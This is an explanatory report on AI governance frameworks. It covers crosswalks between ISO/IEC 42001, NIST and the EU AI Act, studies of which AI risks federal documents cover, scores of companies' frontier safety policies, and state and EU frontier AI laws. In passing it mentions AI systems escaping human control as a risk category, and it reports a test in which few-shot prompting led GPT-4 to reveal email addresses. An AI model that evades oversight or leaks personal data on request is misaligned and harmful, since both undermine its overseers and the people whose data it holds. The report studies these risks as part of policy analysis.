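Farinha's hand-made mappings did better. The test used 138 pairs of items that NIST's guidance on secure software treats as related. Farinha had assigned both items to the same main objective in 42.8% of these pairs, compared with 8.7% after shuffling. This is much better than chance, but more than half of the pairs still fell under different main objectives. One person made all the mappings and had already corrected some after an earlier run of this check, so a fresh test might give a lower figure.

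A smaller test had a similar result. In *AspisAI*, Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026) checked seven of their links between ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework against NIST's references. Four matched exactly and three led to a different control in the same family. They did not count those three as errors, but a company that implements a neighbouring control may fail its audit.

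Newer language models will probably map frameworks more accurately than the ones in these studies. Hamer and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, after its answers matched those of two researchers on 82% of 150 sample pairs. That figure is hard to interpret because if only a fifth of the pairs were related, a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time.

### Attempts at one set of AI controls

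Several groups have gone beyond comparing pairs of AI frameworks and tried to fit many into one scheme. West, Hubbard and Friedman of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law published a crosswalk in 2025 that covers ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify and the NIST framework, along with broader statements such as the Bletchley Declaration. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman proposed a common set of controls for businesses in *The Unified Control Framework* (2025). They work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

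Two later schemes combine ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. Butt and colleagues designed theirs for AI in transport systems. Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (August 2026) presents a general one.

| Scheme | Method | Number of controls | What had no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | Compare the frameworks under NIST's four functions | None given in the executive summary | None listed in the executive summary |
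| Eisenberg and colleagues | Write controls for 50 risks, merge similar ones, then match them to Colorado's 2024 AI law | 42 | A duty to disclose discrimination caused by an AI system |
| Butt and colleagues | Split the three texts into 154 obligations and merge them by fixed tests | 12 | Internal audits, dealings with outside assessors, product registration and marking, work with stakeholders |
| Dhiman | Compare the three texts in five layers and eight subject areas | None given | Differences in legal force, in what each text governs and in how it defines risk |

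Counting controls is a poor way to measure how much the frameworks duplicate each other, because a control can be as broad as its author likes. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that one of their controls might require an entire security programme.

They started with more than 100 controls and merged them into 41, which covered 13 of the 14 requirements they listed in the Colorado law, though their description of the method counts only 12 requirements. The exception was the duty to disclose discrimination, so they added a 42nd control, a general process for responding to incidents. A crosswalk can therefore reveal a real omission, but the new control matches the duty only loosely, because a company could respond to incidents well without disclosing them. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, as Dhiman notes.

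Butt and colleagues give the clearest rules for merging obligations. They ask whether two obligations require the same action on the same thing, whether one document would satisfy an assessor for both, and whether every way of meeting one also meets the other. If the answer to the first question is no, they don't merge the obligations, however similar the wording.

The paper reports that the 12 controls cover 91.7% of the obligations on average. This figure excludes eight of about 45 obligations in the AI Act and ten of 72 items in the NIST framework because they fell outside engineering work. With those included, the controls cover about 76% of each framework. Somebody at the company still has to deal with the excluded obligations.

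They also calculate that a company could replace 37 separate documents with 20. This reduction is an estimate rather than a measured result, because they drew up the list of 37 themselves and tested the scheme on four invented transport projects.

Dhiman's main concern is that tables of matching controls can hide deeper differences. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mostly according to its intended use, while NIST's approach is to measure risk in context. A credit-scoring system might therefore be high-risk in law even if a bank's own tests show little danger. Dhiman recommends recording both the legal classification and the test result instead of averaging them, which seems right, because a good test result doesn't remove a legal duty.

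These mappings have had little independent checking. Eisenberg and colleagues relied mainly on reviews by colleagues, Dhiman worked alone, and Butt and colleagues have yet to ask outside experts whether their mappings are correct. Dhiman's eight subject areas are much like the eight in Butt and colleagues' earlier paper. Dhiman describes the areas as independently derived but had read that paper, so the similarity is weak evidence that either list is right.

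### Same topic, different measurement

Research on company ratings can help sort these disagreements. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The agencies' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" studies why agencies disagree when they rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. It sorts the agencies' indicators into a common list of categories, as someone mapping AI safety frameworks would, and attributes the disagreement to three causes. Differences in measurement account for 56%, as when two agencies both rate labour practices but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits. Differences in scope account for 38%, as when one agency rates lobbying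 and another ignores it. The remaining 6% comes from agencies giving different weights to the same category.

In a crosswalk, differences in scope are fairly easy to see because some requirements have no counterpart, but differences in measurement are easier to miss. If two AI frameworks both require "robustness testing", a table that pairs their headings would show a perfect match, even if the term refers to tests on blurry images in one and tests against deliberate attacks in the other.

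The study's percentages may not apply to AI frameworks, which mostly don't score companies, but another of its findings may. An agency's overall view of a company influenced its ratings in specific categories. Similarly, a mapper who already believes that two frameworks are much alike might use the label "equal" too often.

### Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate count under the EU AI Act?

ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with the EU AI Act, and *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the standard as containing essential elements for the Act's duties on risk and quality management. But certification to the standard does not show that a company complies with the Act, because the certificate concerns the company's management, while the Act also sets requirements for each high-risk system. A company with a well-run process could still sell a hiring tool that works badly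 for some applicants.

The certificate also doesn't give a company a "presumption of conformity" with EU law. A company can claim that presumption if it follows a harmonised standard, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. To create a harmonised standard, the European Commission can ask European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law and then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the company must still comply with the law, but that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence.

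ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully align with the Act. The European standards bodies wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July as the first standard to support the Act.

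According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Publication of the standard alone did not have that legal effect. BSI, the British standards body, had already advertised a presumption of conformity in July, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). A company that relied on this press release would have assumed the presumption applied nearly three months before it did.

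EN 18286 supports only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the standards for risk management, data, bias and cybersecurity were still drafts in April 2026. Until the Commission cites standards on those subjects, companies will need other evidence that they comply. They have some time, because in 2026 lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Dhiman, the rules now apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

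A harmonised standard includes an annex that maps its clauses to the law. Mistakes in this annex would matter more than mistakes in a voluntary crosswalk, because companies can rely on the annex when they deal with regulators. Outsiders may find the drafting process hard to follow. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

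### A bank with a chatbot

A crosswalk between two frameworks can be correct in every row and still be useless if one of them doesn't apply to the system in question. Suppose an American bank wants to use a generative model to draft replies to customers. Its staff plan to govern the model under bank supervisors' guidance on model risk, which they have carefully matched to the NIST framework. If that guidance doesn't cover generative models, the crosswalk won't help them govern this one.

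The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data, which could be qualitative, into quantitative estimates. A system that calculates credit scores clearly fits this definition. A system that writes letters does not obviously fit, although one could argue that it works by estimating the probability of each word. Two people mapping the guidance to another framework could agree about every control in it and still disagree about whether it applies to the letter-writing system.

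The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued newer guidance in April 2026 (SR 26-02 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13). The bank's staff should check the scope of this guidance before matching any of its controls. If it excludes generative models, testing and monitoring the chatbot may still be sensible, but the guidance does not call for that work, and a more detailed crosswalk won't change this.

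The bank could then look for controls elsewhere, such as in the Treasury's AI framework for finance or, for security, the Cyber Risk Institute's Profile. These might fill a gap in advice but not the one in supervision, because a bank can usually drop a voluntary control when it becomes inconvenient. An exclusion from model-risk guidance also would not exempt the chatbot from consumer protection or privacy law. The bank's crosswalk therefore needs separate columns for whether each framework applies to the chatbot, whether it is binding, and whether the bank's controls meet it.

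## Which AI risks governance documents cover and which they leave out

Crosswalks can't reveal a risk that every framework omits, so finding one requires checking many documents against a longer list of risks. Most such research on AI comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and its partners. They compiled a list of risks, coded laws and policies against it, and asked experts how serious each risk is.

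### A list of 24 risk areas

The list comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched for documents that classify the risks of AI in general and kept 43. They later added 31 more, mostly on the advice of experts, bringing the total to 74 in the March 2026 version. Of these, 59 are academic papers or preprints, and the rest are reports from bodies such as NIST and IBM.

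The researchers started with a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, and added or changed categories whenever a risk didn't fit. They ended with 24 risk areas, ranging from privacy and fraud to environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

The frameworks in this version cover between 1 and 20 of the 24 areas, with a median of 8. The researchers left out two of the 74 frameworks, which contained no risks they could code. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the frameworks and privacy in 56%. Only five (7%) cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, as when pricing programs learn to collude. Two cover AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

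A low score isn't necessarily a fault. One of the frameworks that cover a single area is a long study of multi-agent risks, and nobody would expect it to discuss toxic content. The list itself can't include a risk that nobody had written about, because the researchers built it from existing documents.

### What 684 federal documents cover

Catalogues of risks aren't binding, so what laws and official policies cover matters more. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 U.S. federal documents from AGORA, an archive that CSET maintains. The last major activity on each document, such as its proposal or enactment, took place between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

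Every document has a score from 1 to 3 for each of the 24 risk areas. A score of 1 means that it doesn't mention the risk. A score of 2 means that it spends no more than a few sentences on the risk and describes no specific measures. For a 3, it must set out measures with clear procedures, which typically takes at least a paragraph. From these scores, Hung and colleagues calculated two figures for each area:

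breadth = documents that score 2 or 3 / all 684 documents

depth = documents that score 3 / documents that score 2 or 3

AI system security has the greatest breadth, with 332 documents (49%). Only 73 of those reach the top score, so its depth is 22%. The table compares selected areas with the share of Repository frameworks that cover them.

| Risk area | Repository frameworks that cover it | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents that treat it in depth | Depth |
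|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 34% | 332 (49%) | 73 | 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 261 (38%) | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 251 (37%) | 41 | 16% |
| Privacy | 56% | 184 (27%) | 48 | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 30% | 163 (24%) | 72 | 44% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 123 (18%) | 40 | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 87 (13%) | 37 | 43% |
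| Toxic content | 33% | 38 (6%) | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 38 (6%) | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 38 (6%) | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 36 (5%) | 7 | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 21 (3%) | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 16 (2%) | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 9 (1%) | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare | 3% | 0 | 0 | n/a |

No risk area has a depth above 50%. The counts imply that an average document mentions about four of the 24 areas and treats about one in depth.

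Depth alone can mislead. Toxic content has the highest depth of any area, but only 17 documents treat it in detail, compared with 73 for system security. A company that wants detailed guidance on security may have plenty, even though another 259 documents mention the subject only in passing. Only one document covers interactions between AI agents in detail, and it may not apply to a company worried about that risk.

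Federal documents also leave out risks that researchers have described many times. Concentration of power appears in 41% of Repository frameworks but 3% of federal documents. The average Repository framework covers about twice as many areas as the average federal document, but that can't explain a difference of more than tenfold. Another catalogue of this risk would probably add little, because the shortage is of official documents that act on it. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are scarce in both collections.

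Hung and colleagues suggest that some risks, such as privacy and security, receive more coverage in official documents because they fit established regulatory categories. Social risks raise questions about who should gain and who should lose, which are hard to agree on, while multi-agent risks are new and technically hard to monitor. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) adds that the major regulations predate the widespread use of AI agents. The federal count also stops in January 2026, so it would miss any later rules on agents.

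### Finance, insurance and the experts' ratings

Uneven coverage would be reasonable if the neglected risks were minor. To check whether they were, Hung and colleagues used a survey of 272 experts that Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran in late 2025 and reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Among other things, the experts rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors were to each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

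Finance and insurance received a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector, and 36 cover it in depth. For each of the seven broad groups of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents that cover the group mention finance.

Hung and colleagues measured the mismatch between a sector's vulnerability to a risk and its coverage as

gap = (v − 1)/4 − s

v is the experts' rating, which the formula converts to a scale from 0 to 1. s is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, if the experts rate a sector 5 and 30% of the documents on the risk mention it, the gap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. To score a whole sector, Hung and colleagues squared its 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root. Finance and insurance had the largest score of any sector. In a second version, which also took account of depth, finance and health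 care had the two largest.

The size of these gaps means little. Finance could have no gap on a risk rated 5 only if every document about that risk mentioned finance, including documents on unrelated subjects such as military drones. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most gaps are positive because of how they built the measure, and they treat the scores only as a ranking. The ranking changed little when they left out AI welfare or adjusted the formula for depth.

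The ranking may reflect who writes federal documents more than who is unprotected. National security appears in 415 documents and public administration in 392, and more than two-thirds of those cover the sector in depth. One would expect this if many federal documents are instructions to federal agencies on their own use of AI.

Banks and hospitals also have to follow many laws that aren't specifically about AI, and AGORA typically leaves these out. Hung and colleagues therefore say their findings don't show that finance is poorly governed. Finding a real gap would require checking every rule that applies to a particular system, such as a bank's chatbot.

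The survey gives stronger grounds for concern about some of the neglected risks. Airia's *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About*, a software vendor's summary of the results, gives a 12% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, the same as from dangerous capabilities. It gives 11% each for concentration of power and for inequality. Yet 40 federal documents cover dangerous capabilities in depth, two cover environmental harm and one covers concentration of power.

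These percentages are opinions about events with little or no track record. The survey also counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which makes a high figure for environmental harm less surprising. Even so, a twentyfold difference in detailed coverage is hard to defend if the experts are even roughly right, unless general environmental law already covers this harm.

### How far to trust the counts

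Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified about a thousand documents. The researchers chose it after a trial that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Six documents is a small sample for testing a system that classified so many, especially for risks that the documents rarely cover, such as multi-agent risks.

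The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage that isn't there when a document uses governance language. Such false mentions would inflate breadth and could lower depth. If a quarter of the 332 mentions of system security were false and none of those had the top score, the true depth would be 29% instead of 22%. The finding that no area passes 50% could more easily be wrong, because five false mentions of toxic content, none with the top score, would raise the true depth for that area to 17 out of 33, or 52%.

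The "governance failure" category is unusable, though the federal study ranks it second in breadth, with 267 documents. It means that rules and oversight fail to keep up with AI, so a document that merely sets up an oversight body shouldn't count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* states that the model didn't classify documents in this category well enough to support any conclusion that it is among the most covered. Competitive dynamics may have a similar problem, because a model could easily include a bill that urges the United States to win an AI race, even if the bill doesn't address the dangers of competition.

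The federal study also has a labelling error. Its appendix swaps two definitions, listing the one for cyberattacks and weapons under fraud and the one for fraud under cyberattacks. One of these areas has 160 mentions and the other 112, but it isn't clear which is which. The error also casts doubt on the study's statement that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance.

The low counts for neglected risks are more reliable. A model that overcounts coverage is unlikely to find only nine documents on multi-agent risks if there are many more, although it could miss some that describe the problem in unfamiliar words.

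The value of the 684 documents is harder to judge because they include proposed bills as well as enacted laws, and each counts equally. A section of a flood-monitoring act about a hydrology research fellowship has the same weight as a major executive order. Some of the measures that passed took more than a year to do so, including the flood-monitoring section, which took 664 days.

A detailed and binding document may also fail to protect anyone. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, of the auditing company Eticas, traced the risk of leaking personal data through seven frameworks that address it. They then took results from a public test of GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, in which testers gave the model email addresses and recorded how often it revealed them. The model revealed none of the addresses when simply asked, 51% after being shown one example of such a leak, and 84% after three.

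The document count would be seven at any of these leak rates. Eticas sells audits, so it has a commercial reason to argue that lists of risks aren't enough, but the test results come from other researchers.

### Other documents and other countries

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's wider map includes about 1,000 documents. System security, robustness, privacy and transparency are again among the most covered areas, and AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort and the concentration of power are among the least. This only weakly confirms the federal results, because the 684 federal documents come from the same archive and the same model coded both sets. Most documents in the wider collection are also American, and many are proposals.

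MIT AI Risk Initiative researchers found that the documents mention risks most often when they discuss deploying and monitoring an AI system, and less often when they discuss collecting its data. The Repository has a similar imbalance, with 62% of its risks arising after deployment and 13% before. People rather than the model coded the Repository, so the imbalance is probably real. It could leave a gap if a system is already dangerous during development, for example because someone could steal it.

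*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed the laws, policies and practical arrangements of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. It found that most of the countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating AI systems and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country can therefore have an AI strategy and an agency to run it but no reliable way to learn that something has gone wrong.

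Lists of safeguards also cover some types more than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 safeguards from 13 documents, including a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and a NIST guide to generative AI, and sorted them into 23 types. Two types, testing and auditing (127) and risk management (125), account for 30% of the total. Safeguards that align a model with human goals and values were rare.

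Part of this clustering comes from how the researchers defined the categories. "Risk management" included both a formal method of hazard analysis and extra checks before buying an AI product, which have little in common. The researchers acknowledge that the category needs splitting. They also checked the collection by hand after finding that their AI assistants had missed some safeguards, merged others and invented a few.

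Many of the safeguards in the scan didn't specify which risk they were for, which is a reason to be careful about calling a neglected risk a gap. A rule that requires a developer to test for all foreseeable harms might lead it to test how its agents interact, even if the rule never mentions multi-agent risks. But the developer might also run only the tests it already knows, and we can't tell from the text alone which is more likely.

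### Whether new documents spread out or cluster

The Repository contained more than 700 risks in 23 areas in August 2024, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. By March 2026, the number of risks had more than doubled to 1,725, but the number of areas had grown only to 24. The new area was evidently multi-agent risks, since none of the original 43 frameworks covers them.

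The frameworks added later cover somewhat more risk areas. Among frameworks whose risks the researchers could code, the median is 7 areas in the original group and 9 in the later one. Some of the later additions are older works that the first search missed, so the difference isn't purely a trend over time.

The frameworks cover the 24 risk areas more unevenly than chance would predict. If coverage were random, each area would appear in about 35% of the frameworks, and nearly all areas would fall between 24% and 46%. Six areas are above that range, including discrimination, privacy, and cyberattacks and weapons. Five are below it, including multi-agent risks and AI welfare.

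Two frameworks together cover all 24 risk areas on the list. Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 classification covers 13, and a 2025 framework by Risto Uuk and colleagues covers 18, including the 11 that the earlier one lacks. The other 72 frameworks add no further areas. Some of the repetition may still be useful, because a later framework may describe a risk better or explain it to different readers. The areas are also broad, so a framework can cover one and still omit important risks within it.

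Catalogues of AI risks mostly cover the same areas and are slow to add new ones. The evidence on laws and official policies is less complete. Hung and colleagues combined six years of federal documents, so their findings show that attention is concentrated but not whether the newest documents are broader than the oldest. Company safety frameworks are narrower by design, focusing on a few severe risks.

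Detailed measures are more clearly in short supply than lists of risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues counted at least 74 risk taxonomies and criticized almost all of them for only naming risks. They added another taxonomy, with 70 categories, and showed how to turn one of its risks into a test. In the federal collection, only one document has detailed measures on multi-agent risks.

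## What AI companies' safety frameworks and the new laws have in common

Most AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on the same few severe risks. METR listed the risks that twelve company policies covered in December 2025. Eleven mention chemical or biological weapons, and eleven mention cyberattacks or malware. Eight deal with AI systems that escape human control or automate AI research. Only two mention discrimination, which 63% of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository cover.

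The policies also share much of their structure. METR found that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Commitments that could lead a company to give up a product are less common. Nine policies set conditions for not releasing a model, eight set conditions for halting its development, and seven commit to tests designed to reveal everything a model can do.

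### What the twelve policies cover between them

METR recorded whether a policy includes an element, however briefly. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored how fully the same twelve policies meet 65 criteria, which it adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. A policy can score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and wording such as "we will" earns a higher score than "we may consider".

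Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers then asked how well a company could do by borrowing from its competitors. They took the highest score that any company earned on each criterion and combined those 65 scores with the usual weights:

peer ceiling = Σⱼ wⱼ × maxᵢ(sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is company i's score on criterion j, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The result was 54%, which is 20 points above the best real policy.

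| Group of criteria | Median policy | Best single policy | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The policies clearly aren't pure duplicates, because if they were, the 54% ceiling would be no higher than the best policy's score. A company that copied OpenAI's approach to the first two groups and Anthropic's to the other two would score only about 38%. To reach 54%, it would have to pick individual clauses from different companies' policies, such as G42's management committee for AI risk or NVIDIA's promise to test its emergency plans with regular safety drills.

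Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five that SaferAI considered leaders in the field. Those five could learn from the others, but a company with less capable models may find it easier to make promises that it doesn't expect to act on soon.

Even the pooled policy would lose nearly half the marks, partly because no company does some of the things being scored. Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three score no more than 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but the current one doesn't.

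No company states how much risk it will accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. A complete statement would give both a probability and a level of harm, as in SaferAI's example of less than a 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million.

Most of the policies mention the danger of AI systems escaping human control, but their measures against it are also weak. The median score for these measures is 6%, and the highest is 30%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do or behaviour they would like to see, which may be all they can honestly offer while the research problem is unsolved.

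Copying more from each other would help companies with some of these weaknesses but not others. The median governance score is 20% and the ceiling is 75%, so good practices exist that most companies haven't adopted. For risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%. Companies may have nothing better to copy there, because nobody has worked out how to set and check a tolerance for AI catastrophes. Combining all twelve existing policies would leave this gap.

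The pooled policy is also hypothetical. Each company's framework binds only that company, so G42's risk committee won't catch a mistake at Cohere. Even with twelve company frameworks, each model is checked only under its own developer's.

The companies' policies can still fail together, because several of them judge risk by comparison with competitors. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had already developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. If one company lowers its standards, it can give the others grounds to lower theirs. The companies argue that a developer with fixed limits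 could lose ground to a less careful one. That is a real concern, but it doesn't make the policies any more independent of each other.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored companies on the promises in their published policies, so a company that published strict rules and ignored them would score higher than one with good internal practices and a short policy. The scores also don't measure the quality of a promise. A company can earn marks for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to identify a dangerous model.

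The scoring also depends on judgement. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. The review made the scores more consistent, but we can't tell from them how much independent scorers would have differed. The peer ceiling is probably a little too high, because it uses the best of twelve scores on each criterion, and the best score is more likely to be one where the scorers were generous.

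A different benchmark can change the ranking. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third in its ranking, but a score from an outside organization would have been more convincing.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their policies while SaferAI was working, and the new versions are vaguer in places. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, but replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

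The 34% for Anthropic refers to version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally if it can't put adequate safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main justification for dropping this commitment was a collective action problem, since the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. The new version also adds sections on risk reports and their external review.

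The Future of Life Institute assessed the companies again using evidence up to 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies it graded got better than a C+, with Anthropic scoring 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. These grades also cover technical work and documented harms, so they don't show whether the frameworks alone would now score above 34%. The institute found that some of the fuller frameworks published before the legal deadlines still didn't make clear who has the authority to decide.

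### Where the laws agree

Laws could fill gaps in company policies by requiring what no company offers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules up to June 2026. Six are American state laws or bills, one of which was vetoed. The others are the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a legislative proposal from Anthropic.

All nine require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess its models for dangerous capabilities and take measures to reduce the risks. Nearly all also call for security measures, such as protecting model weights. The leading companies had already promised to do most of this.

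The agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent endorsements would be. CSIS describes the rules as evolving together, with many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups involved each time. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another of its working groups and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after the veto.

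American legislators also copied one another. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's SB 53. Illinois then enacted SB 315 on the same template, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

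Copying should make compliance cheaper, since a company can reuse its work. But the provisions that remained were mostly those that companies objected to least. Legislators removed a ban on developers deploying high-risk models from an early version of the RAISE Act, and removed compulsory outside evaluation from both the RAISE Act and SB 53. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states quickly settling on its lighter approach after it passed.

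Illinois's new law follows the same template but goes further on outside checks than SB 53 and most company policies. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. Of the twelve company policies, only G42's and Anthropic's firmly committed to regular outside reviews of compliance, and SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. But the Illinois auditor checks compliance with duties such as writing a framework and following it, so a developer could pass the audit without stating how much risk it accepts.

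### Where they disagree

The three state laws and the EU's rules differ more in what they cover than in what they require. The table compares them, based on CSIS's analysis and the text of the Illinois law.

| Question | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Those above 10^25 operations, plus smaller ones that the AI Office designates |
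| Which risks? | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control | Also large-scale manipulation and other risks to society |
| How much harm? | A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A serious incident can be one death, a serious cybersecurity breach, a violation of fundamental rights or serious environmental harm |

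CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to see how much the first row matters. In May 2026, the estimates put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All were fairly old by then, so the estimates probably miss newer models whose developers don't disclose how much computing they used. Even so, the EU's threshold must cover more models at any given time, because it is ten times lower.

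The second row shows a larger gap for anyone who relies on American law. A developer could comply with all three state laws without assessing whether its model can manipulate voters on a large scale. It might do so anyway, but most of the company policies also leave out manipulation.

The rules also differ in how precise a company must be. SB 53 and the EU Code both cover risk thresholds. METR quotes the two passages together, and a crosswalk could easily pair them. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, while the Code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Few of the twelve company policies had numerical thresholds when SaferAI scored them, so the Code's requirement is new. A developer could probably satisfy SB 53 by describing the vague thresholds it already has.

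### Stolen weights

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model whose developer is subject to all three state laws and has signed the EU Code. The table shows whom the developer must tell and by when. California's deadline comes from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, Illinois's from the statute as published by its General Assembly, and New York's from PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the amended RAISE Act. The EU deadline comes from CSIS.

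| Rules | In force | Whom to tell | Deadline | When a theft of weights counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | If it results in death or bodily injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred | If it results in death or bodily injury |
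| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit duties from 2028) | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | If it results in death or bodily injury |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt |

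Suppose the developer discovers the theft on 1 March 2027 and nobody has been hurt. It would have to tell the AI Office by 6 March if the theft counts as a serious breach, which seems very likely. These laws would not require it to tell any of the three states.

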